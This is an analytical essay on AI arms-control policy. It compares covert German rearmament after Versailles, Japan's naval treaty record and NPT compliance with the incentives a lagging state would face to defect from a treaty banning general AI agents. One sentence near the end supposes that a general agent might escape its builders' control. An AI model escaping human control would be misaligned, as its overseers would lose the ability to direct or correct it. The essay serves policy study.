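The Treaty of Versailles banned the weapons Germany would have needed to catch up with its rivals. German officers worked on those weapons in secret, and in 1935 the government openly rejected the limits. This history partly supports the argument that a state kept behind by a tool-only AI treaty will defect. But Germany mostly hedged until 1933, and it stayed far weaker than its neighbours for more than a decade.

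### What the treaty banned

Part V of the treaty took effect in January 1920 and cut the German army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. The army could only keep order at home and guard the borders. Germany had to disband the General Staff, the officers who planned its wars, and could not re-create it "in any form" (*Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, annotated edition, Office of the Historian, US State Department).

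The treaty limited Germany's navy to 15,000 men and a few dozen ships, the largest of which were six ageing battleships, according to the Office of the Historian's *Naval clauses*. It barred Germany from building or buying submarines, even for commercial use, and banned tanks, armoured cars and poison gas. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses* (1919) also lists the ban on an air force, the end of conscription and the demilitarisation of the Rhineland, the German region bordering France.

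This was the most extreme form of lock-in, since a country that may own no tanks stays at zero however many its rivals build. The limits also applied only to Germany. Its delegation had offered to give up conscription if other states did the same within two years. The Allies refused, but described German disarmament as one of the "first steps" towards a general reduction in arms, which never came. Burns and Urquidi (1968), in *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US arms control agency, doubt that this failure legally released Germany from the limits. But they think it gave Germans a strong moral argument and prepared the British and American public to accept the end of the limits.

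### Secret work inside Germany

General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army from 1920 to 1926, preserved the General Staff by spreading its work across several offices. The most important was the Truppenamt, or Troop Office, which handled operations, organisation and training. Allied inspectors discovered this arrangement in 1923 and 1924. It is not clear that the arrangement broke the treaty, because even a small army needs planners, and the historian Harold Gordon considered the office legal. By 1930, British officials had noticed that the defence ministry's telephone directory contained a section called "Generalstab" that the official army list omitted.

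The army also trained more men than it could legally employ. It discharged some soldiers long before their twelve-year terms ended and gave others a few months of instruction. Britain's military attaché in Berlin estimated that about 7,000 men received such training in 1929. Private groups, including the Stahlhelm, a league of war veterans, trained many more. General Milne, the head of the British army, had reports that these groups could supply two million partly trained men.

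These men would have had little to fight with. In February 1927, General Wilhelm Heye told the German cabinet that the army had hidden about 350,000 rifles, 12,000 machine guns and 675 artillery pieces. He thought the ammunition would last for one day of battle.

Seeckt had wanted to keep ministers out of such matters, and wrote in 1922 that the government must not even have official knowledge of his talks with the Soviet Union. But the historian Hans Gatzke, whose study Burns and Urquidi cite, found that leading members of every cabinet in the 1920s knew in general what the army was doing, and that some helped. An AI treaty could face the same problem if a country's armed forces ran a project that its diplomats could sincerely deny.

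### Partners abroad

The Soviet Union was Germany's most useful partner. Both countries opposed the postwar order and wanted to destroy Poland, which had taken territory from Germany and defeated the Red Army. They restored normal relations in the Treaty of Rapallo in April 1922. In War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind*, the historian Ian Johnson describes how German companies then took over Soviet arms factories, partly with money the German army had hidden from its government. Most of these ventures failed, and from 1925 the two armies turned to shared bases.

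| Base | German work there | Scale or result |
|---|---|---|
| Lipetsk, 500 km south-east of Moscow | Training aircrew and testing military aircraft | Nearly 1,000 Germans lived there over the years, and all seven German aircraft makers sent prototypes |
| Kama, at Kazan, 800 km east of Moscow | Training tank officers and testing tanks | Engineers from Krupp, Daimler and MAN worked on designs that led to the Panzer I to IV |
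| Tomka, near Samara | Testing poison gas and medical treatments | Gas tests in Russia convinced German commanders that gas did not suit mobile warfare |

The Soviet Union expected something in return. German officers taught Soviet ones, and Soviet engineers copied German designs, sometimes from stolen blueprints. According to a Soviet report, the tank school led to the redesign of most of the country's armoured vehicles. A state that hosted another country's secret AI project would probably also learn how to build a general agent, which could lead it to defect as well.

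The German navy kept up with submarine design by subsidising the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, a company founded in The Hague, in the Netherlands, in 1922. Burns and Urquidi suggest that this may have been a legal way around the treaty, even though the navy funded it, because private firms did the work abroad. An AI treaty would have the same gap if it banned general agents on a state's own territory but let the state pay a foreign company to train one.

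Krupp, Germany's main gunmaker, took a large stake in the Swedish arms company Bofors, where it could continue work on artillery. A Krupp memorandum that came to light after 1945 describes an agreement with the defence ministry in January 1922 "jointly to circumvent" the treaty, though Burns and Urquidi note that the historian who quotes it cites no other documents. By 1930, British intelligence had reports of German arms work in Sweden, Switzerland, the Netherlands and Finland, most of which Milne thought was experimental design.

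### Lawful effort inside the limits

Much of Germany's preparation was legal under the treaty. Seeckt treated his 100,000 men as a cadre, a trained core around which a much larger army could form. Burns and Urquidi conclude that Germany's military strength grew before 1933 mainly through lawful means such as careful recruitment, good leadership and discipline, and much less through cheating. The Allies tried to restrict the use of the army as a cadre. After claims that it contained 40,000 non-commissioned officers, far more than it needed for its size, they ruled in 1926 that such officers could make up at most a quarter of the enlisted men.

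The navy's new Deutschland-class armoured ships also officially stayed within the treaty's limits, which let Germany replace its old battleships with ships of up to 10,000 tons. Work on the first one began in June 1928, according to the Office of the Historian. Its designers saved weight by welding the hull and used the savings for armour and guns, which gave it striking power comparable to a battleship's. Foreigners called the type a "pocket battleship". The treaty capped ships' weight as a proxy for fighting power, much as MIRI's draft caps computation as a proxy for capability. Both caps give engineers a strong reason to get more out of each ton or unit of computation they are allowed.

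Some preparations fell between lawful effort and cheating. Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the British attaché, reported in early 1932 that German units were receiving dummy anti-tank guns. The barrels were wooden, but the carriages, shields and sights were real. If the army had secretly made steel barrels and stored them nearby, soldiers could have completed the guns in a few hours. A tool-only treaty would permit similar hedging.

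### What the inspectors achieved

The Allies sent three control commissions, for land, sea and air forces. The land commission had 337 officers and about 700 other men to inspect an industrial country of about sixty million people. Inspectors had trouble deciding what counted as a weapon, because nitrogen compounds went into both fertiliser and gunpowder, and the same machines made sporting and military rifles. German liaison officers delayed visits or failed to appear, which gave factory managers an excuse to turn inspectors away.

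Even so, the inspectors achieved a lot. According to the military commission's president, by 1923 the Allies had destroyed more equipment than Germany had owned when the war began. Germany did not resume making tanks and aircraft at home until 1931, and did not make them in large numbers until after 1933.

The inspectors could report violations but not punish them, so they relied on their governments to pressure Germany. In May 1921, the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, which led Germany to carry out most of the remaining terms by that autumn. In January 1923, France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr because Germany had fallen behind on war reparations. Germany then stopped cooperating, and inspections practically ceased for nearly two years. The occupation gave Germany another reason to cheat, and Burns and Urquidi date its systematic evasion of the treaty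 from then.

When inspections resumed in September 1924, inspectors made almost 800 visits in six weeks. They found that most of the old violations remained and that there were new ones, including illegal short-term training. In response, the Allies delayed their withdrawal from the northern Rhineland, and in June 1925 they gave Germany a list of thirteen violations. Krupp began to demolish its large gunmaking plants that October. Withholding something Germany wanted seems to have worked better than seizing something it had, although relations were also improving for other reasons.

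That improvement helped end the inspections. Britain was impatient to finish, and Germany argued that its remaining violations were too small to justify foreign supervision. On 3 December 1926, the *Manchester Guardian* revealed that the German army was secretly bringing munitions from the Soviet Union. The scandal brought down the German government. Eight days after the article, the Allies announced that they would withdraw the inspectors anyway. The last commission closed on 31 January 1927, and Lipetsk then expanded greatly.

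The commission wrote in its final report, quoted in War on the Rocks, that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming." Burns and Urquidi conclude instead that the Allies had achieved their main aim. Both judgements could be largely right, because the inspectors were describing what German officers wanted, while the historians were assessing what the army could do.

Burns and Urquidi also claim that no important violation escaped the inspectors. The claim is stronger for work inside Germany than for work abroad, because the inspectors lacked access to Lipetsk and Kazan, and Germany's cooperation with the Soviet Union did not become public until 1926. Inspectors under an AI treaty would have the same problem if a member trained its agent in a country that had not joined.

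### Why known violations brought little response

The Allies often agreed on the facts but disagreed about what they meant. At the San Remo conference in April 1920, the British and Italian prime ministers thought Germany was struggling to comply amid domestic disorder, while the French premier thought it was cheating. Giving Germany more time was the right response if it was unable to comply, but would only encourage it if it was unwilling. Even the heads of the military commission's branches reached different conclusions.

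After 1927, the League of Nations was responsible for inspections but never carried out any in Germany. France continued to complain through the committee of Allied ambassadors, sometimes about trivial matters such as military bands playing in the Rhineland. Britain refused to sign these complaints, arguing that the committee no longer had authority. British officers also knew about the more serious violations, but Milne did not consider the German army a threat to peace. Marshall-Cornwall thought that "petty restrictions engender petty evasions", but he warned that the danger was growing.

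France made a more serious attempt in 1933, when it compiled a dossier on German rearmament and asked Britain to check it. The British War Office agreed with about 90% of the evidence. The Foreign Office delayed its reply for months because it feared damaging the disarmament talks in Geneva. In January 1934, it warned that taking the case to the League would cause "a direct conflict between our two countries", and France apparently dropped the matter.

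Britain also objected that its evidence came from secret sources it couldn't reveal. Inspectors could have established the same facts in public, but they had left seven years earlier. An AI treaty that relied on intelligence agencies could face the same problem. Johnson also blames American indifference, British sympathy for Germany and the commercial interests of both countries. France was more willing to act but not strong enough to do so alone.

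Yet Berenice Carroll, a historian who studied the army's mobilisation plans, found no significant increase in German rearmament after the inspectors left in 1927. She thinks the government was still deterred by the risk to its wider foreign policy, by foreign intelligence and by possible League sanctions, and that many Germans supported disarmament. The depression after 1929 also left little money for weapons. Staying mostly within the treaty was still worth more to Germany than open defection.

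### From secret expansion to open repudiation

Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and decided late that year to triple the army to 300,000 men. The estimates in the table, which Burns and Urquidi take from later historians, differ on how quickly the army grew.

| Date | Estimated size of the army |
|---|---|
| 1931–32 | 96,000 to 100,000 |
| April 1933 | 102,000 to 130,000 |
| Autumn 1933 | 110,000 to 160,000 |
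| April 1934 | 170,000 to 215,000 |
| Autumn 1934 | 240,000 to 290,000 |
| March 1935 | 380,000 |

Hitler was still careful not to provoke France, which could have seized the Saar, a coal region that the League had governed since the war. Its people voted in January 1935 to rejoin Germany, and Germany took control on 1 March. Hitler announced on 9 March that Germany had an air force, and a week later he restored conscription and set a new target of 36 divisions, about 550,000 men. Until its return, the Saar had given Germany one reason for restraint, much like the assets that Patell and Guest would place with a third party.

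The League's Council condemned Germany in April, and Germany rejected the resolution. On 18 June, Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement. It allowed Germany a fleet of up to 35% of the tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies, and up to 45% for submarines, which Versailles had banned. According to the Office of the Historian, Germany had been building a navy for several years regardless of the treaty, and Britain wanted to bring it into the wider system of naval limits. But by breaking the rules, Germany had won concessions it had failed to get through negotiation. It denounced the agreement in April 1939.

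Germany's deception changed along with its policy. According to the CIA's *Long Term Deception*, Barton Whaley, who wrote *Covert German Rearmament*, divided the years between the wars into three phases, each with its own German aims and methods. Early on, Germany hid its rearmament. After the Saar vote, Hitler exaggerated his strength, according to a study that Burns and Urquidi cite.

French officers were already overestimating Germany's military strength. In February 1934, Marshal Pétain told his government that Germany had 840,000 trained men, a figure that was so high largely because French estimates included the Nazi party's paramilitary groups. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, France did not realise how much stronger its own forces were. A state that had secretly worked on a general agent might benefit from a similar bluff, because its rivals would find it hard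 to tell an unfinished system from a working one.

### How much the secret work mattered

Burns and Urquidi think the evasions before 1933 added little to Germany's strength. In 1931 the army had ten tanks and 70 aircraft. In March 1933 its commanders reported enough ammunition for two weeks of war with Poland. Hitler's plan for an army of 300,000 men then took more than eighteen months to carry out, because the army was short of weapons and equipment. If the secret programme had prepared Germany for a quick breakout, the expansion should have gone more smoothly.

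Johnson gives the secret work far more weight, arguing in War on the Rocks that Hitler could not have launched his wars of conquest without the technical results of Soviet-German cooperation. The people who trained at Lipetsk became the core of the new air force, and companies were ready to mass-produce weapons they had tested as prototypes. Building only prototypes also let Germany keep up with foreign technology at a fraction of the cost of a full army. University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German Soviet alliance*, an account of his book *Faustian Bargain*, also says Germany could not have built thousands of modern tanks and planes in six years without the partnership.

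The disagreement is partly about what to measure. Burns and Urquidi count weapons and soldiers, and the secret work produced few of either. Johnson looks at designs and experience, which such counts leave out but which take a long time to acquire. He also had access to Russian and company archives that were still closed when Burns and Urquidi wrote in 1968. His evidence makes it likely that the secret bases saved Germany several years in developing tanks and aircraft. His stronger claim, that Hitler's wars would have been impossible without them, is harder to establish. Germany might have bought more designs abroad, or started later and fought with worse equipment. Most of the money, factories and recruits also came only after 1933.

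Counting chips or finished systems under an AI treaty could likewise miss the most important part of a secret programme. A few hundred people who had practised the right methods might leave no large data centre to find, but they could shorten breakout time once their government decided to defect.

### How far the comparison holds

The German case supports three parts of the argument that lagging states have incentives to defect. Bans on whole categories of weapons led Germany to focus its secret work on those categories. Partners abroad provided space, factories and cover that Germany lacked at home. The Allies learned of many violations but could not agree on a response, so detection alone did not protect the treaty.

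The German case is weaker evidence about whether a state would stay in a treaty it chose to join. Germany signed under threat of renewed war, and the terms bound Germany while leaving its neighbours armed. In 1929, the British and French armies were each at least three and a half times Germany's legal limit. A tool-only treaty would ban general agents for the leader too, and a lagging state could bargain over the terms before joining. Both differences should make staying more attractive than it was for Germany, although a treaty with strong lock-in, or one that powerful states forced on weaker ones, would lose much of this advantage.

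German officers also knew that the weapons they wanted would work, because they had faced tanks and aircraft in the war. Nobody has built a general agent, so a lagging state couldn't be sure that its project would succeed. A general agent might also escape its builders' control, which a tank can't do. Germany's temptation to cheat was therefore probably stronger than a lagging state's would be, at least if that state's leaders took that danger seriously.

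In other ways, AI could be harder to control. A prototype tank gave Germany no power until factories had built thousands more, and the Allies had about two years to act while the army grew. A government could copy a working general agent much faster than Germany could build tanks. But training an agent would probably take a large data centre that other states could notice, while testing a tank took only a few engineers and an empty field. The best chance to intervene under an AI treaty would therefore probably come before the first agent worked, whereas the Allies' best chance came after Germany had finished its prototypes.

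## Unequal arms treaties that states joined by choice

Germany accepted the Versailles limits because the alternative was renewed war. Two other treaties also set unequal limits, but the disadvantaged states could have refused to sign. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan fewer battleships than Britain or the United States, and Japan stayed in it for almost thirteen years before giving notice. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets five states have nuclear weapons and forbids them to every other member. Most members have complied for more than half a century.

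### What Japan agreed to in 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Japan and Britain were all building or planning new capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers, the largest warships of the time). In November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building, scrap many ships and fix the relative size of their fleets. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, prints the full treaty, including the agreed limits.

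| Power | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American limit | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France and Italy, each | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

The first three limits are in the ratio 5:5:3. With a few exceptions, members could not start new capital ships for ten years. They had to tell each other the size and building dates of new ships, but the treaty did not provide for inspectors.

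### Why Japan accepted 60%

Japanese naval planners wanted a fleet with 70% of American strength because they believed that the American fleet needed an advantage of at least 1.5 to 1 to cross the Pacific and win. At 70%, the American advantage would be 1.43 to 1, and by their calculation Japan could defend itself. At 60%, the advantage would be 1.67 to 1, and it could not.

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and chief delegate, accepted 60% anyway. The historian Sadao Asada examines his decision in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). Kato had admitted to a parliamentary committee in 1919 that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "we are simply not up to it". Japan was in a recession, and he thought a naval race would ruin it financially. He also thought avoiding war with the United States through diplomacy was the essence of national defence.

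Hughes argued that 60% was generous. In the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram sent during the conference, he put the existing ratio nearer to 10:5 than 10:6 and warned that the alternative was competitive building. The Japanese delegation calculated that it already had 70.5% of American strength, according to 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). Hughes had counted the work already done on unfinished ships, which favoured the country with the larger building programme. Governments negotiating chip quotas from current holdings could similarly disagree about whether to count chips on order.

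If Hughes was right about where an open race would lead, the treaty left Japan better off, like the lagging state in the earlier example of a freeze. But Congress might not have paid for the whole American programme. John Maurer, one of the book's editors, disputes Bruce Berkowitz's claim that domestic limits on spending would have stopped the race without a treaty. He points out that earlier talks had failed and that Britain had reluctantly decided to compete. Japan's choice depended on what its leaders expected, and its navy minister expected Japan to lose the race.

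In return, Kato also got an agreement that the United States, Britain and Japan would not build new bases or strengthen existing ones on many of their Pacific islands. The ban covered Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong, but not Hawaii or Singapore. Without strong forward bases, an American fleet would reach the western Pacific with less fuel and fewer places to make repairs, so the 60% ratio was less dangerous than the planners had calculated. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that the exchange gave Japan naval dominance in the region. Hughes believed Congress would refuse to pay for the bases in peacetime, so he gave up little that he expected to get. One American critic, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), called the argument over the ratio "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective.

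An AI treaty could include a similar exchange. The leading state might keep more computing power but give up the uses its rival fears most, such as preparing cyberattacks on power grids. These promises would be harder to check than a ban on naval bases.

The United States also knew how far Japan would go. Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute in 2010, says American code-breakers read Japanese cables during the talks, which helped confirm what it would take to get Japan to agree to 60%. Better intelligence tools could give a leading state the same advantage.

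Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, never accepted the ratio. He argued that the United States could turn its factories to shipbuilding as soon as war began, so Japan needed a larger fleet in peacetime to be equally safe. A lagging state could make the same argument about general agents if conversion is high.

### How competition moved to cruisers

The treaty limited other warships, apart from carriers, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns each, but didn't limit how many a country could build. In March 1922, Papers Past's *The Naval Holiday* reported the navy minister's prediction that countries would compete in smaller ships and submarines and then need another conference.

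Japan announced a large programme of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that year, and the other powers soon followed, according to *Treaty Cruiser*. Designers built up to the limit, and the heavy cruiser, with 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, became a standard type. Several of Japan's exceeded the permitted weight. Japanese planners came to regard heavy cruisers as "semi-capital ships", as Asada describes in Goldstein and Maurer. They planned to use these cruisers and large submarines to weaken the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, before the main battle.

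The United States, Britain and Japan tried to limit these ships at Geneva in 1927. The American admiral Hilary Jones warned the Japanese that if they rejected a 60% ratio, his country would use its unlimited wealth to obtain it through an arms race. Japan's delegates were willing to accept about 65% in cruisers and destroyers, but their superiors in Tokyo refused. The talks failed mainly because Britain and the United States couldn't agree on cruisers.

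A tool-only treaty would probably also shift competition towards whatever it left legal. The naval powers could measure cruisers and include them in a later treaty, but AI developers might create a powerful new kind of tool faster than governments could agree on how to define it.

### What the London treaty changed

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 set limits for the smaller ships and extended the pause in battleship building, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives as 1931 to 1936. The tonnages below come from the treaty text on Papers Past, a New Zealand digital archive, and the percentages are calculated from them.

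| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan's share of the American limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| All four | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

Japan got almost exactly the 70% of American strength it wanted overall. The United States also agreed to delay its last heavy cruisers, which Dingman says would have left Japan with 72% of American strength in that category in 1935. But Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, cared most about heavy cruisers and submarines. Japan's heavy cruiser strength was above 80% of the American level in 1930, and the treaty would let the United States build until Japan had only 60%. Equality in submarines didn't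 satisfy him either, because he wanted 78,000 tons whatever the Americans had. According to a newspaper report in a U.S. State Department telegram, he also objected that Japan couldn't build new submarines before 1936.

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms, arguing that Japan couldn't win an arms race and that failure would endanger international stability. Emperor Hirohito supported him. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930 after a dispute over whether the cabinet had usurped the emperor's command of the armed forces. Hamaguchi was shot six weeks later and died of the wound the following year.

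### Why Japan gave notice in 1934

The Washington treaty would run until at least the end of 1936, and any member could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Saito, in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, explained that Japan wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. Hull (1934), the American secretary of state, expressed regret in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew a treaty.

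Japan now wanted the same upper limit for every navy. Saito had told reporters in November that the ratio also involved "the question of prestige", according to Papers Past. When Britain and the United States rejected a common limit, the Japanese delegation walked out of a second London conference in January 1936.

The ratio alone can't explain the timing, because the capital-ship limits hadn't changed since 1922. In 1928, a committee of senior Japanese naval officers still found the Washington treaty "on the whole advantageous" because it restrained two industrial powers that could outbuild Japan. The London treaty then gave Japan a better overall ratio for smaller ships, yet opposition to naval limits grew.

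Domestic politics had changed much more. The navy minister who negotiated the Washington treaty died in 1923, and Kato Kanji built a faction that opposed the treaty. Osumi Mineo, navy minister from 1933 to 1936, forced out many of the senior officers who supported naval limits. After Hamaguchi was shot, civilian politicians also knew that defending the limits was dangerous.

In 1931 Japan also invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and it later left the League of Nations over the international response. The 1928 committee had seen no dispute with the United States serious enough to cause a war, but a dissenting opinion attached to its report predicted a war over China. The invasion made that forecast look more plausible. A government that expects to fight another country has less reason to accept having the smaller navy, even if the ratio once seemed reasonable.

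The ratio did contribute to Japan's departure. It gave Kato Kanji's faction a simple grievance, and it constrained Japan more once the United States began to use its full allowance. Congress had authorised few new ships in the 1920s, but after 1933 President Roosevelt ordered more cruisers and persuaded Congress to approve over a hundred ships. A Japanese spokesman, quoted in Papers Past's *Naval Policy*, said in January 1936 that the American building "causes uneasiness in Japan", though it was within the treaty's limits. This is a version of the commitment problem described earlier, because Japan could expect its relative strength to fall even if everyone complied.

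Manchuria and the anti-treaty faction probably explain most of the timing of Japan's withdrawal, while the ratio helps to explain why Japan demanded equality. Nobody can know whether Japan would have stayed under equal limits, but a navy preparing for war over China might have wanted more ships than any treaty allowed. Japan's decision also shows that expecting to lose an arms race does not always deter a state from leaving a treaty. Earlier leaders had accepted inequality because they expected to lose the race, but the officers who replaced them chose to leave despite the same industrial disadvantage.

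### The record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT recognises only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear states, because they tested a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their nuclear materials, in return for access to civil nuclear technology. The five must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but have no deadline. The NPT thus rewards states that developed the technology before a cut-off date, as a frozen-frontier AI treaty might.

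About 190 states have joined, and in 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely even though the five had kept their weapons. The table shows the main exceptions.

| State | Record | Main threats it saw | Protection from a nuclear ally |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Never joined; tested in 1974 and 1998 | China and Pakistan | No formal guarantee |
| Pakistan | Never joined; tested in 1998 | India | American ties that didn't prevent its defeat by India in 1971 |
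| Israel | Never joined; widely believed to have nuclear weapons | Arab states and Iran | American support, but no defence treaty |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985; announced withdrawal in 2003; tested in 2006 | United States and South Korea | Lost Soviet support around 1990; kept a less certain Chinese alliance |
| Iraq | Member with a secret programme until 1991 | Iran and Israel | None |
| Libya | Member with a secret programme until 2003 | United States and Israel | None |

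Iran hid enrichment work until 2002, and inspectors concluded that a building Israel bombed in Syria in 2007 was very likely an undeclared reactor. Counting both, five of more than 180 non-nuclear members, or fewer than 3%, ran large secret projects that broke the treaty's rules. That percentage makes the treaty look more effective than it was, since most members couldn't have built a weapon. If only forty could have, the share that broke the rules this way would be one in eight.

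### Why most members complied

Many governments had no use for a nuclear weapon. It would have cost a great deal, worried their neighbours and solved none of their main problems. A general agent might be harder to give up, because even a state with no military rival could want one for writing software, discovering drugs and increasing national income.

Protection by an ally explains some of the harder cases. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build nuclear weapons and faced nuclear-armed rivals, but the United States had promised to defend them. South Korea began a secret weapons project in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing some of its troops. Washington threatened to cut its support, and South Korea joined the NPT in 1975. But an alliance is neither necessary nor always enough. Sweden gave up its weapons research without a formal ally, and Britain and France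 built their own bombs despite American protection.

American pressure worked on South Korea because the United States could threaten to withdraw protection that South Korea needed. American pressure also ended secret nuclear work in Taiwan in the 1970s and again in 1988. It was less effective against North Korea, which depended little on the United States and could shell Seoul if attacked. Libya gave up its nuclear programme after years of sanctions, the invasion of Iraq and the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Eight years later, rebels overthrew its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, with help from NATO air strikes. North Korea has cited his fate as a reason to keep its weapons.

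Inspections have a mixed record. Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly visited sites that governments had declared. Iraq hid part of its weapons work in other buildings at a nuclear centre that inspectors visited regularly, and they learned how large the programme was only after the Gulf War. The agency then gained broader powers in countries that agreed to them. Inspectors did better in North Korea, where in 1992 they found chemical evidence that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. Their discovery didn't stop the programme, because other governments couldn't agree on a response they were willing to risk.

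### Whether the defectors were the weakest or the most threatened

Apart from three former Soviet republics that had inherited them, no non-nuclear member had nuclear weapons when it joined, so the number of weapons can't explain why some cheated and others complied. Wealth and technical skill don't explain it well either. Germany and Japan complied even though they could have built weapons more easily than most, and the poorest states, which couldn't have built them, also complied. The states that cheated or stayed out were mostly between these extremes. They had enough money and expertise to try, a serious enemy, and no ally they fully trusted.

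South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons as its security improved. It had built six outside the NPT while fighting in Angola. It dismantled them as the war ended and Cuban troops began to leave, and it joined the treaty in 1991. The government was also preparing to give up white minority rule and may not have wanted its successors to inherit a bomb. As with Japan, domestic politics and security pushed in the same direction, so their effects are hard to separate.

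Threats don't predict every case. Egypt had fought several wars with Israel but ratified the NPT in 1981, after the two countries made peace. Libya faced American air strikes in 1986, but it had wanted a bomb long before then, and its leader's desire for status probably mattered too.

### What the cases imply for a lagging state

Inequality alone is a poor predictor of defection. Japan accepted 60% of the American and British limits on capital ship tonnage when its leaders expected to do worse in an open arms race. It gave notice of withdrawal after its leadership changed and the risk of war grew. Most NPT members agreed to have no nuclear weapons. A lagging state would be most likely to break a tool-only treaty if it felt threatened, had no reliable protector and thought it could do better in a race. This fits the earlier formula for when a state would gain by defecting.

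The two treaties are useful comparisons for different kinds of state. The NPT best fits a middle power, which might accept a ban in return for protection or under pressure from stronger countries. It is a weak guide to China because it never required a great power to give up its weapons. China had already tested a bomb and joined as one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Nobody could offer China an American security guarantee against the United States, or pressure it as the United States pressured South Korea.

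Japan is the closer comparison for a near-peer. It stayed in its treaty for more than a decade without outside protection, because it gained security in its own region and feared the alternative. It gave two years' notice before leaving, so its rivals had time to prepare. A state close to completing a general agent might give no warning.

One naval treaty and a handful of nuclear programmes are too few cases to estimate how often lagging states defect or to isolate the effect of inequality. The nuclear cases also weren't independent, since Libya, Iran and North Korea all bought technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan.

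States also chose whether to join. Suppose ten of a hundred states badly want a weapon and all ten refuse to sign. The other ninety might comply perfectly even if the treaty had no effect on their behaviour. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the NPT for roughly this reason, so its members' compliance is weak evidence of how such states would have behaved inside it. The record also leaves out undiscovered cheating. Iraq's programme might have stayed hidden for years longer if Saddam Hussein hadn't invaded Kuwait.

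## Sharing tools to keep lagging states in the treaty

The NPT promised its non-nuclear members help with civil nuclear technology. A tool-only treaty could include a similar bargain, giving lagging states access to tools, computing power or their benefits in return for not building general agents. The main objection is that a state could divert what it receives to a prohibited use. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

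### How sharing changes the decision to defect

In the earlier formula, a state compares the value of a secret project with V, the value of staying in the treaty. Access to the leader's tools raises V. The threat of losing that access lowers C, the payoff if others catch the state cheating, but only if the state has come to depend on the tools. Suppose its hospitals adopt the leader's X-ray reader. If they keep all their radiologists, losing the tool puts them back where they started, but if they have let half of them go, losing it leaves patients worse off than if the hospitals had never adopted it.

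With the earlier illustrative values and a 10% chance that others stop the project, defection was worth 0.214 and staying was worth 0.15. The table assumes that access to the shared tools adds 0.05 to V and that a state dependent on them would lose another 0.2 if it were cut off.

| What the leader offers | Value of defecting | Value of staying | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.214 | 0.15 | Defects |
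| Access the state could do without | 0.214 | 0.20 | Defects |
| Access the state depends on | 0.194 | 0.20 | Complies |

The benefit deters cheating more than the threat does, because a compliant state always receives the benefit, while a cheater is cut off only if it is caught. If the chance of being caught is 10%, adding 0.01 to V deters as much as adding 0.1 to the penalty. Better inspections would make the threat a stronger deterrent.

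Sharing can also make cheating more attractive, so whether a bargain helps depends on what the leader shares. If the shared technology raised p, the chance that a general agent restores parity, from 0.4 to 0.5, defection would be worth 0.275 to the dependent state. Access would then have to add 0.125 to V, instead of about 0.04, to keep the state in the treaty.

### What the leader could share

| Shared item | Effect on the gap in tools | Can the leader withdraw it? | Help towards a general agent |
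|---|---|---|---|
| Finished outputs, such as medicines | Almost none, though people benefit | Only future supplies | Almost none |
| Use of tools over a network | Large while access lasts | Yes, within hours | Little from a narrow tool, more from a coding model |
| Model weights | Large until the leader trains a better model | No | Little from a narrow model, much from a general one |
| Chips | Large for several years | Partly, by refusing replacements | Much |
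| Know-how | Slow to appear but lasting | No | Much, if it concerns training large models |

Finished outputs, such as medicines, are the safest to share because studying them doesn't teach anyone how to build a general agent. But they don't address the fear behind premise 1. A government that worries about attacks on its power grid will still worry after its hospitals receive cheaper medicine, so outputs alone may add little to V for a state whose main concern is security.

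Access over a network gives the lagging state much more. The leader keeps the model on its own machines, the user sends a request, and only the answer crosses the border. Users can still copy some of the model's ability through distillation, which earlier estimates suggest takes little computing, so the leader would have to limit how many answers each user could collect. A coding model's answers would be useful for many kinds of AI work, whereas a protein predictor's would only teach a copy to predict proteins.

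The leader's engineers could also see what the lagging state's ministries and companies asked the tools, so the state might allow the tools in hospitals but not in its foreign ministry. If it paid for access, the money would help the leader's companies buy more chips. The gap in what the two countries could build would then keep growing, even though the lagging state's people could do nearly everything the leader's people could.

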